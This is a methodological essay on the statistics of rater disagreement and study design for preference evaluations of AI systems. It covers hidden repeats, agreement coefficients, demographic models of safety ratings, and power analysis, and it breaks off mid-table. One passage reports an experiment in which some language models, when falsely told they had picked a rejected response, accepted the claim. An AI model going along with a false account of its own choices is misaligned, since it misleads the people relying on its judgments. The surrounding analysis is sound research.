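Two recent papers take opposite views of rater disagreement. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, who score each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and then give an overall rating. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into a rating, and treated any reviewer's departure from that rule as bias. Removing the bias would change nearly 16% of the conference's decisions, under a simplified model of how those decisions are made. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*,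 Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) argue that disagreement about whether a text is polite or offensive is not an error to correct. They estimate a separate average for each demographic group.

Whether to treat rater disagreement as error or as a difference in preference depends on the decision the ratings inform. In peer review, even differences in taste can count as error, because a paper gets only a few reviewers and its authors can fairly complain if the outcome depends on whose taste they happened to draw. A chatbot developer can instead act on those differences as preferences, for example by keeping the old version available after learning that a third of users dislike the new one. In both cases the analyst has to know how much of the disagreement reflects stable preferences.

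### What a significant average can hide

Suppose raters' latent preferences for B follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters below zero prefer A, and they make up about 38% of the total (Φ(−0.3) = 0.38). If 100 such raters each judged the same 20 items, the average preference for B would typically have a p-value below 0.01. A paper that reported only this result would not show that more than a third of raters prefer A.

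With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would still be 0.3, but only about 0.1% of raters would prefer A. Counting the raters whose own averages favour A doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, because single judgments are noisy. With the logistic noise used earlier, the approximate counts would be:

| Standard deviation between raters | Raters who prefer A | Appear to, after 4 judgments each | Appear to, after 100 judgments each |
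|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 41% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 37% | 7% |

With only four judgments from each rater, a divided population looks almost the same as a nearly unanimous one. A mixed model is more reliable than counting because it accounts for the noise in so few judgments.

### Four sources of disagreement

Raters may disagree because they have different preferences, use the scale differently, aren't paying attention, or would answer differently on another day. A single judgment per rater and item can't separate all of these causes. In the six-by-four example, R3's grade on P4 is 0.21 higher than the rater and item averages predict. R3 may particularly like B's answer to that prompt, or may have been grading more generously than usual at that moment.

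| Source | What it looks like | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Different preferences | Some raters keep choosing A and others keep choosing B | Hidden repeats of items that several raters share |
| Scale use | Raters choose the same winner but give consistently stronger or weaker grades | Shared items that range from close to one-sided |
| Inattention | A rater prefers a plainly worse response, or picks the same side whatever is there | Items with a known answer, and repeats with the sides swapped |
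| Instability | A rater gets the plain cases right but changes sides on close ones | Hidden repeats after a delay |

Differences in how raters use a scale are easiest to detect when there is an independent measure of how much the items differ. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), which studies how groups' safety scores respond to the severity of the content, used a dataset with five expert ratings for each prompt-image pair. On average, 4.09 of the five experts gave the same rating. If two groups both score the images in the experts' order but one rarely uses the top grade, they probably use the scale differently.

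### Hidden repeats

In a hidden repeat, a rater judges an item again without being told that it is a repeat. The researcher should swap the positions of the two responses, because a rater who always picks the response on the right would otherwise look perfectly consistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026) ran this check on eight language models that compared responses containing advertising. After the swap, a stable judge should reverse its choice of A or B and still judge ties as ties. The models failed to do so in 31.4% of cases on average.

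Repeating a graded comparison with the sides swapped also measures side bias. Suppose a rater favours the right-hand response by 2 when B is on the right, and by 1 when B is on the left. Half the difference, 0.5, estimates the preference for B, and half the sum, 1.5, estimates the preference for the right-hand side.

The analyst can also use repeats to split the residual variance. After recoding every grade as a preference for B, the analyst takes half the average squared difference between a rater's two answers to estimate the variance within a rater, including any side bias. If this estimate were 0.10 in the six-by-four example, most of the residual variance of 0.14 would be instability, and the remaining 0.04 would reflect stable tastes about particular prompts.

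*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used hidden repeats with a five-grade scale. Participants compared two answers to their own earlier ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when the original grade was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better".

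The team therefore tested its models only on the "much better" judgments. The evidence for such a major restriction was weak. Even if the repeats were independent, a gap of this size between 46 strong and 29 slight preferences would have a p-value of about 0.17.

Suppose each judgment matches the rater's stable preference with probability q, independently of the others. A rater's two judgments of the same pair then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals the overall rate of 68% when q is 0.8. By the same calculation, two raters with identical preferences would agree on only 68% of pairs. If different raters judging the same items agreed at that rate, their disagreements would therefore not be evidence that their preferences differed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could not make this comparison because each participant judged different queries.

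### The choice-blindness experiments

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions whether raters have stable preferences at all. Fifty crowd workers each chose the better of two AI responses for 20 prompts. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to justify it. In four of the 20 cases, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as their selection.

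Participants noticed the switch in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never noticed it. Earlier experiments of this kind, which psychologists call *choice blindness* experiments, found similar results for photographs of faces, where people missed 87% of switches. Wu also traced the content of each justification:

| Justification | Share of switched cases |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen response | 9% |
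| Described the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response shown | 21% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 35.5% |

Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the way a researcher asks affects what they report. The experiment supports this only indirectly. It tested whether people notice a switched text when they see it alone, and nobody had to choose between the same two responses again. A rater could miss the switch and still make the same choice a week later. About a third of the justifications matched the original choice, which suggests that many participants retained something of it. Wu leaves repeat testing to future work. The 68% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more direct evidence about stability, though it comes from only ten people.

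Using AI judges does not remove the problem. In a calm tone, Wu falsely told 15 language models that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the models that objected were relying on their own written reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only its choice, without written reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

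Wu also reversed some of the choices in the preference data before using it to train reward models, which learn to score responses. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the closest 30% of choices nearly destroyed the signal, but this is harsher than real instability because an unsure rater picks the less preferred response up to half the time rather than every time.

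### What agreement coefficients measure

Many studies summarise disagreement with a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For grades treated as numbers, disagreement is the average squared difference between two grades. Observed disagreement compares grades of the same item, and chance disagreement compares grades drawn from the whole table. In the six-by-four example, these are 1.08 and 4.26, so alpha is 0.75. With only P2 and P3, observed disagreement would be almost the same, at 1.07, but alpha would fall to 0.12. It would fall because those two prompts are more alike, which lowers chance disagreement, even though the raters are no less consistent on them.

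Alpha also can't show why raters disagree. If all items are equally difficult and there are no ties, alpha can't distinguish a population in which every rater has a 65% chance of choosing B on each item from one in which 65% of raters always choose B and the rest always choose A.

| | Everyone wavers | Two fixed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that favour B | 65% | 65% |
| Agreement between two raters | 54.5% | 54.5% |
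| Alpha | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement of a rater with their own earlier choice | 54.5% | 100% |
| Raters who prefer A | 0% | 35% |

Only the hidden repeats distinguish the two populations. A low alpha doesn't show that the raters were careless, but it means that another small group of raters might give different labels, which matters if the labels will train a model.

Researchers can also compare agreement within a group with agreement between its members and everyone else. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) did this for ratings of harmful images. The agreement coefficient within demographic groups averaged only 0.25, and people of the same gender, age group or ethnicity did not agree with each other much more than raters in general did. These broad categories explain little of the disagreement, but these coefficients don't show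 whether the rest comes from differences in preference or from error.

### Homan and colleagues on safety ratings

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, used a statistical model to look for differences between groups. Their data, from the DICES project, cover 252 raters in the United States and India, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 rater-conversation pairs. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about the last reply. The researchers coded the reply as unsafe if any answer was "unsafe", as unsure if no answer was "unsafe" but at least one was "unsure", and otherwise as safe.

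In one conversation, the chatbot responded cheerfully to a user who mentioned a lynching tree. Of the 23 Black raters in that phase of the study, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. This case is an illustration, so it can't show how common such gaps are.

To estimate general patterns, Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian ordinal models with a probit link and random intercepts for raters and conversations. Some versions added ethnicity, gender, age and education, and the fullest let the effects of the other characteristics differ by ethnicity. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe. The paper also emphasises these interactions, given here in latent standard deviations:

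| Interaction | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian × woman | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |
| South Asian × woman | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 |
| Indigenous × high school education or less | 1.14 | −0.23 to 2.75 |

The first row means that the gap between women's and men's tendency to answer "unsafe" was 0.77 lower among East Asian raters than among White raters. The paper takes the last row to mean that Indigenous raters with less education were 3.12 times more likely to report unsafe content. The 3.12 is e^1.14, which would be an odds ratio with a logit link but isn't one with a probit link.

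The interactions barely improved the model's predictions. Homan and colleagues compared models by *expected log predictive density*, which estimates how well a model would predict new data (higher is better). Adding interactions raised it by 25 points in the full data, from −47,374 to −47,349, and by 4 to 6 points in the conversations that experts had rated for severity. Homan and colleagues give no standard errors for these differences and acknowledge that predictive power was roughly the same.

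Adding the demographic terms raised the figure by far more, about 9,000, but much of that increase probably comes from missing data. Forty-four raters, 17% of the pool, did not report their ethnicity, and the software drops such raters by default when a model includes ethnicity. A model scored on fewer ratings gets a total closer to zero, and here the total moved 16% closer to zero.

A better measure is how much raters still differ once the model accounts for their demographics. The standard deviation between raters was 0.85 without demographic terms and 0.81 with all of them and their interactions (converted back from the exponentiated figures in the paper's tables), so nearly all the variation was between people within the same demographic groups.

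### Small groups and shrinkage

The education result compares two groups within the only ten Indigenous raters. If they split evenly, and the standard deviation between raters is 0.85, the difference between the two groups of five has a standard error of about 0.54, however many conversations each person rates. The model also has 56 interaction terms, so a few would look this one-sided by chance.

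Shrinkage offers little protection against false alarms here, because the models shrink the estimates for individual raters and conversations but treat the demographic effects as ordinary coefficients with very wide priors. Treating the interactions as random effects too would give more protection. If they had a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate of 1.14 would shrink to about 0.15. But this could also hide a real difference in a small minority, and the only good remedy is to recruit more people from that group. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) did so for ratings of AI-generated images, with 23 to 25 raters in each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity.

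The evidence is stronger for another finding about Indigenous raters. Their estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts called benign to 53% for those they called extreme, a rise of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 points for White raters. The interval for this interaction excluded zero. The interaction also depends on differences within each rater's own answers, so a rater's overall strictness largely cancels out.

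A later analysis supports the conclusion that demographics explain little of the variation between raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted similar models to eight datasets, including the larger part of DICES. Adding age, gender and ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by 5.25% on average, and adding the rater's cultural region reduced it by 5.08%. But they also estimate that about 10% of items would wrongly pass as safe if raters from some cultures were left out. Groups that differ little on average can still differ sharply on particular items, which a model with only rater intercepts would miss.

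One of the eight datasets was PRISM, the earlier study whose participants PRISM-X invited back. Saakyan and colleagues note that only the person who held each PRISM conversation rated it. If people from one country gave worse safety ratings, they might be stricter, or they might have raised subjects that chatbots handle badly.

All these ratings are of single texts or images, so they partly reflect how strict each rater is. Demographics could explain a larger or smaller share of the disagreement in graded preferences.

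### Excluding raters

Homan and colleagues also removed 31 raters, about 11% of the original pool. They flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeatedly gave the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly, then inspected each case by hand. Using disagreement as a criterion is circular here because the study is about disagreement.

Suppose a team applied such a rule to the population with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and removed the 11% of raters who most favoured A. The average preference for B would rise from 0.30 to 0.51, and the share who prefer A would fall from 38% to 31%. The rule can also affect some groups more than others. Google Research's *Building AI for the pluralistic society* reports that Black annotators agreed with the majority label significantly less often than other annotators.

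The DICES data allow a check on who was removed. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, excluded 19 of the 123 American raters in the fully crossed part of the data, for reasons such as suspiciously fast work or identical answers throughout. Comparing the pool before and after gives these figures:

| Group | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 62 (8%) |
| Men | 14 of 61 (23%) |
| Black | 6 of 29 (21%) |
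| Asian | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Multiracial | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| White | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Latine | 0 of 22 (0%) |

Male raters were almost three times as likely as female raters to be excluded (p ≈ 0.02). The men may have been less careful. But if many of the excluded men had answered "safe" throughout, removing them would also change the estimated gap between men and women. Aroyo and colleagues kept the flagged raters in the published dataset, so other researchers can run an analysis with and without them. They also say that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

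Comparing raters with experts doesn't settle which of them made mistakes. In the same data, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse was true in 4%. This imbalance suggests a lower threshold among experts for calling a conversation unsafe, more than it suggests carelessness by the crowd. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023), which compared the two sets of labels, likewise argues that conclusions can depend on who judges safety and who defines it.

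The safest grounds for excluding a rater from a preference study don't depend on which system the rater likes. They include failing items with an obvious answer and always choosing the same side. Reversing a choice on a hidden repeat is a poor reason if the two responses were close, because an attentive rater with no strong preference will do that often. The team should set its exclusion rules before looking at the results and report the average and the spread with and without the excluded raters.

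### Camps of raters

The figure of 38% depends on the assumption that preferences follow a bell curve. Other populations have the same mean of 0.3 and the same standard deviation of 1:

| Population | Raters who prefer A |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 38% |
| 80% of raters at 0.8, 20% at −1.7 | 20% |
| Half of raters at 1.3, half at −0.7 | 50% |

A *latent-class* or *mixture* model allows for such camps. The analyst chooses the number of classes, and the software estimates each class's size and typical preference, along with the probability that each rater belongs to it. Assigning a rater to a class with confidence takes many judgments from that rater. In the population with a 20% minority, a rater who chooses A in three out of four judgments, with no ties, has only a 53% probability of belonging to the minority. For a rater who chooses A in eight out of ten, the probability is 97%.

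The classes may not correspond to distinct groups of raters. Two classes can fit a skewed but continuous spread of opinion better than one normal distribution does, and adding more classes often improves the fit further. Differences in how raters use the scale can also produce classes, such as a class of people who give extreme grades. A class centred on zero might contain people who don't care which system they get, or people who weren't reading the responses. Items with a known answer can separate those two groups.

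## How many raters, items and repeated ratings a study needs

A study needs many judgments from each rater to sort raters into groups with different preferences, and many prompts to generalise to new ones. A team has to divide its budget between the two before it has any grades to analyse. Few teams plan this formally. Card and colleagues found that only one of 86 papers with relevant human evaluations reported a power analysis.

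### Power by simulation

Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The analyst invents many datasets in which the true preference is known, analyses each one as planned, and counts how often the analysis detects it. For graded preferences, the steps are:

1. Choose the estimand and the smallest preference worth detecting. Suppose the team wants to know whether new raters would prefer B on new prompts, and would ignore an average below half a grade.
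2. Take the variances from a pilot. In the six-by-four example they are 0.40 for raters, 2.09 for items and 0.14 for the remainder, which give standard deviations of 0.63, 1.45 and 0.37.
3. Simulate the grades. Draw a deviation for each rater, one for each item and a remainder for each judgment, and add them to the true preference of 0.5. A rater at +0.6, an item at −1.3 and a remainder of +0.2 give 0, or "about the same". Round other totals to the nearest grade between −3 and +3.
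4. Run the planned analysis, including any rule for simplifying a model that fails to converge.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. Power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction.
6. Set the true preference to 0 and start again. The share of significant results in either direction is now the false-positive rate.

Step 6 identifies tests that seem powerful only because they produce too many false positives, such as the t-test on rater means when the claim covers new prompts. If the planned analysis is an ordinal model, step 3 should draw latent preferences and convert them to ratings using thresholds.

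Step 1 should not use the pilot's own estimate as the true preference. In the example, that estimate is 0.71 with an interval from −1.5 to 2.9, which is too wide to be much use for planning. The pilot's variances are also uncertain. With six raters, the 95% confidence interval for the rater variance runs from about 0.1 to 2.6, so the simulation should cover several plausible values.

For simple designs, the crossed formula gives an approximate answer without simulation, and Judd and colleagues provide a web application for it. If 24 raters all judge the same 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.32 and the power to detect half a grade is about 33%, even though the study collects 600 judgments.

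Success rates estimated by simulation have sampling error. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to plan a study of pairwise comparisons, with a target success rate of 90%. In 300 simulations, a sample size of 60 succeeded 87% of the time (95% confidence interval 83% to 91%) and a sample size of 80 succeeded 92% of the time (89% to 95%). The interval for 80 includes values below the target. Running 2,000 simulations would have narrowed it to about one percentage point on either side.

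That study counted a simulation as a success if it recovered the correct ranking of the systems, which suits a study meant to rank them. But equally good systems have no correct ranking, so this definition can't be used in step 6. A team that also wants to claim that one system is better needs to check false positives separately.

### Whether to add raters or prompts

Doubling the raters in the six-by-four example costs as much as doubling the prompts, since either produces 48 judgments. The benefits are very different, and they reverse if the rater and item variances change places:

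| Design | Standard error in the example | Standard error with the variances swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 6 raters, 4 prompts | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 12 raters, 4 prompts | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 6 raters, 8 prompts | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The middle column describes systems that are good at different things, so the winner depends on the prompt. The last column might describe two systems that differ mainly in tone, so each person prefers the same system on every prompt, but people disagree about which one.

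Judd and colleagues give two rules of thumb for crossed designs. Enlarging the sample with the larger variance helps more, and if the variances are similar, enlarging the smaller sample helps more. For example, if a study has 300 raters and ten prompts with similar variances, adding ten prompts helps much more than adding ten raters.

The second rule applies to most published evaluations of language systems. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, each based on people's ratings of a new model and its best competitor. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of annotators was three. Card and colleagues then estimated variances from several large public datasets and used them to simulate what such studies could detect. Under the higher variances, which were typical of most of the datasets, three workers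 and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a grade on a five-grade scale. Even under the lower variances, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

In the high-variance setting, adding workers would improve precision more than adding items, because there are only three workers. By a rough calculation, variation among them accounts for 86% of the variance of the estimated difference between models. Doubling the workers would lower the standard error from 0.068 to 0.049, while doubling the items would lower it only to 0.066. The first rule alone would favour more items, because preferences between models vary more across items (standard deviation 0.14) than across workers (0.11).

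Three-worker studies are probably less reliable than these simulations suggest. Card and colleagues counted a result as significant when t exceeded 1.96, the cutoff for large samples. With three workers, that cutoff would give false positives about 15% of the time. A cutoff that kept them at 5% would reduce the power to detect a difference of 0.2 from over 80% to about half.

### One rating on each item, or several

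Card and colleagues conclude that evaluations need more raters per item. In their simulations every rater judges every item, so the number of raters per item equals the number in the study. In a real study these numbers can differ, because 24 raters can all judge the same prompts or each judge different ones.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this choice with machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents, by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese (counting one human translation in each set). Three translators rated every document. Riley and colleagues then drew smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether pairs of studies agreed. They called a pair stable if every significant difference between two systems in the first study went in the same direction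 in the second.

For the same total number of ratings, rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable results than rating n/2 documents twice each. This held even though the stability measure may have favored the smaller set, since a study that finds fewer significant differences has fewer that can be contradicted.

The crossed formula, rewritten for a fixed budget, explains the result. If raters share the work equally, then

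variance of the mean = rater variance/number of raters + (ratings per item × item variance + residual variance)/total judgments

Ratings per item appear only once, as a multiplier of the item variance, so raising them can never make the average more precise. The example's variances give these figures for 24 raters who make 25 judgments each, when the true preference is half a grade:

| Ratings per item | Items | Standard error | Approximate power |
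|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.23 | 58% |
| 24 | 25 | 0.32 | 33% |

These figures depend on the pilot's estimate of rater variance. If the true variance were 1.2 instead of 0.40, power in the first row would fall to about 54%, and only more raters would restore it.

Riley and colleagues also found that rankings were much more stable when the same rater judged all systems' translations of a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. When a study compares only two systems, the rater already sees both responses to a prompt. In a study of three or more systems, the same rater should judge all the pairs for a given prompt.

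They weakly favour normalising scores by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This also does not transfer to a comparison of two systems, because a rater's mean there is the rater's preference for B. Subtracting it would set every rater's preference to zero and erase the result.

### The case for many ratings per item

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more sensitive. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the metric, the study needed at least 25 raters per item.

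However, the models that Homan and colleagues consider predict how people will rate something, such as how toxic a comment is. For each item, the analyst measures the distance between the average of the model's responses and the average of the human ratings, then averages these distances over the items. The model with the smaller average distance is better. Homan and colleagues fitted probability distributions to real ratings and used these distributions to simulate human raters, a model that matched the raters, and a second model whose answers were slightly distorted.

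A distance can't be negative, so noise in the averages doesn't cancel across items. It increases both models' errors and hides the difference between them. Suppose individual responses vary around an item's true average with a standard deviation of 1. One model is right on average and the other is off by 0.3 on every item. With 1,000 human ratings and as many responses from each model, a rough calculation gives:

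| Ratings per item | Items | Gap between the two errors | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.19 | 3.7 |

Averaging many ratings per item reduces the noise before the analyst calculates the distance. Estimating an average grade doesn't require many ratings per item, because ratings that are too favourable to B on some items offset ratings that are too unfavourable on others.

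In Homan and colleagues' results, the best balance between items and ratings per item depends on the measure. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. Their explanation is that a small change in an item's score often does not change which model wins it.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to categorical ratings. For every dataset, at least one measure reached significance with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. A team can count on so few ratings being enough only if it has chosen that measure in advance. Two of the researchers advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters per item for capturing the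 range of opinion.

### What changes when raters judge many items

Homan and colleagues treated the ratings of different items as independent. Pandita and colleagues removed this assumption in their multi-level bootstrap study, the simulation on DICES described at the start. A *bootstrap* builds new datasets by drawing from an existing one with replacement, so the same item or rater can appear more than once. They compared three ways of drawing raters:

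| Scheme | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | drawn from the whole dataset | one set for all the items |
| Separate for each item | drawn from the whole dataset | a new set for every item, from the people who rated it |
| Batches | drawn within randomly chosen batches | one set for each batch |

One of the two simulated models again had a share of its labels scrambled. The team repeated each comparison 1,000 times for eight performance measures, budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, and 1 to 100 labels per item.

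On DICES, keeping each rater's labels together raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 at 5,000 labels, as already described. It also raised the p-value for mean absolute error from 0.020 to 0.032 at 1,000 labels, and the best number of labels per item went from 40 to 100. Each of these p-values is the lowest the team found after trying 15 different numbers of labels per item, so a study that fixed its design in advance would typically get a higher one.

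The effect on budgets was larger for the social media comments, which raters had labelled in batches of 20. These are the smallest budgets that gave a significant difference when the team scrambled 30% of the second model's labels:

| Measure | Separate raters for each item | Raters kept together within batches |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 |
| Recall | 500 | 2,500 |
| Precision | 1,000 | 2,500 |
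| Mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 |

The fivefold increases are approximate because the team tested only a few budgets. A budget of 250 was too small under the first scheme and 1,000 was too small under the second, so the true increase for accuracy could be between twofold and tenfold. The size of the difference matters even more. When the team scrambled 20% of the labels instead of 30%, accuracy on DICES did not reach significance at any budget under the fully crossed scheme.

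Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators seriously consider more annotators per item. For averages, their results support the narrower recommendation to use more annotators. In the fully crossed scheme, every annotator labels every item, so 5,000 labels with 40 per item means that 40 people each label the same 125 items. With one label per item, one person would label all 5,000 items. Because the number of labels per item always equals the number of annotators, the scheme can't show whether it helps to have several people label the same item or just to have more people in the study.

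The batch scheme comes closer to separating the two. With one label per item, 2,500 comments still involve about 125 raters, one for each batch. One label per item also gave the best results for accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall). For mean absolute error, 20 labels per item was best, consistent with the argument about distances. But each comment in that dataset had only five raters, so 20 labels per comment means drawing each person's label about four times, which can't show what 15 more people would have said. Pandita and colleagues describe such oversampling as an imperfect substitute for a larger pool of raters.

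### Matching the budget to the target

Studies disagree about how many ratings each item needs mostly because they estimate different things. A team that wants to know which of two systems people prefer on average should spread its judgments over as many items and raters as possible. The evidence for this is good because Riley and colleagues' experiment agrees with the formula, although it used expert raters and tested only translation. Careless raters would increase the residual variance, but the effect of that variance in the formula depends on the total number of judgments, so carelessness is no reason to concentrate judgments on fewer items.

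A team that needs a reliable score for each item, whether for training labels or to find the prompts on which B fails, has to collect several ratings per item. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, three people scored language learners' answers. The variance between answers was 0.871 and the residual variance was 0.391. *Reliability*, the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between answers, is therefore 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69 for one rater. Averaging three raters' scores divides the residual variance by three and raises reliability to 0.87, and a fourth rater would raise it to 0.90. These figures assume that the same people score every answer. If different people scored different answers, their differences in strictness would add 0.145 to the residual variance, and reliability with three raters would fall to 0.83.

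Describing the range of opinion about a single item takes many more raters. If raters are evenly split on an item, a sample of five gives the share who prefer B to within about 44 percentage points, and a sample of 100 gives it to within about 10. The spread of raters' overall preferences is easier to measure. It requires several judgments from each rater, but if prompts are assigned at random, raters don't have to judge the same ones.

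One study can estimate the average preference and also measure how much raters disagree. Suppose each of the 24 raters judges 20 prompts of their own and five that everybody judges. Using only the 480 separate prompts, the analyst can estimate the average preference with a standard error of 0.146, compared with 0.143 if all 600 judgments had gone to separate prompts. The analyst can then use the five shared prompts to measure how much raters disagree about the same responses. Pooling all 600 judgments with equal weight would raise the standard error to 0.19, because each shared prompt would count 24 times as much as a separate one.

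### Judgments per rater and hidden repeats

If recruiting and instructing raters cost nothing, using a new rater for every judgment would give the most power. Miller (2023) examined a similar choice in *How Many Participants?*, using 19 effects from eight large reaction-time datasets. For a fixed total number of trials, power was usually higher with many participants and few trials each. The exceptions depended on how an effect changed with practice. Raters may also need a few items to get used to a scale and may grow careless later, so a pilot should compare early judgments with late ones.

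When each rater has separate prompts, the number of judgments per rater that gives the most precision for the money is

√(cost of a rater/cost of a judgment × variance within a rater/variance between raters)

In the example, the variance within a rater is the sum of the item and residual variances, 2.09 + 0.14 = 2.23. If recruiting a rater costs as much as 20 judgments, the result is √(20 × 2.23/0.40), or about 11 judgments per rater. If the variance between raters were 0.04 instead of 0.40, the result would be about 33.

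Hidden repeats add almost nothing to the precision of the average, because the rater and the item are the same both times. They are useful for measuring how stable raters are, and a modest number is enough for that. If raters choose the same response again about 68% of the time, 75 repeats estimate that rate to within about 11 percentage points, and 300 to within about 5. Five repeats from each of 24 raters, 120 in total, would estimate it to within about 8 points.

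## Keeping the grades or reducing them to wins and losses

Many analysts collect grades and then reduce each one to a win or a loss. Google's 2025 arena study of AI tutors reported win rates. Meta had raters grade how much better one response was than the other. Liu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) that Meta then trained Llama 3 on only the two strongest grades, treated them as equal and discarded the rest.

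Wins and losses are easy to count and explain, and they depend less than grades do on how a rater uses the scale. As the earlier comparison of raters showed, narrow thresholds greatly raise a rater's share of "much better" grades but change the share of wins far less. Using wins and losses also lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, provided they treat ties alike.

### What the reduction loses

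Reducing the grades to wins, ties and losses lowers statistical power modestly. Suppose there are seven grades with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, the judgments are independent, and the true preference is small. An analyst who keeps only wins, ties and losses then needs about 10% more judgments than one who uses the grades fully. If raters have to choose A or B with no middle option, this rises to about 29%.

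In the six-by-four example, a t-test on each rater's wins minus losses gives a p-value of 0.060, compared with 0.047 for the mean grades. If only "better" and "much better" count as wins, the p-value is 0.042. An analyst who reduces the grades to wins and losses still has to decide where to cut the scale, and here that decision determines whether the result is significant.

Reducing grades to wins and losses also hides the trade-off Lumley raises between many small gains and a few large losses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but the record would be the same if all three differences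 were trivial, so the data cannot show which model to choose.

Collecting more votes on each pair doesn't solve this, because fixing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous advice can have the same win rate. Nearly everybody prefers the improved response in both cases.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on wins and losses. Some of that gap may come from units, since the second model produces scores in log-odds, which need not match amounts of money. The payments were also hypothetical. The theorem is stronger evidence than the experiment, and it applies partly to grades too, because "much better" covers both a large improvement and an enormous one.

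A forced choice creates a different problem when raters are indifferent. HelpSteer2-Preference offered no middle grade, and raters preferred the second response more often by 5.1 percentage points. Of that lead, 3.7 points came from "slightly better" judgments (18.5% against 14.8%). If part of the lead is side bias, the bias is concentrated in the judgments where raters had the weakest preferences. Counting wins gives those judgments as much weight as firm preferences.

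### Dropping, splitting or modelling ties

An analyst who does allow ties can drop them, count each as half a win for both systems, or use a model with a separate probability for them. Let d be B's strength minus A's, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The two models with ties mentioned earlier then give these probabilities:

- **Rao–Kupper:** P(B wins) = σ(d − t) and P(A wins) = σ(−d − t), where t is a threshold. The remaining probability belongs to ties.
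- **Davidson:** the probabilities of a win for B, a tie and a win for A are in the ratio e^(d/2) : c : e^(−d/2), where c sets how common ties are.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace the difference to the reasoning behind each model. Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive differences below a certain size. Davidson wanted the ratio of B's wins to A's wins to depend only on the strengths of A and B. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's model can be split into two steps. The first models whether there is a winner, and the second uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for which one wins.

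The six-by-four example has 14 wins for B, five for A and five ties:

| Treatment | B's share | Estimate of d |
|---|---|---|
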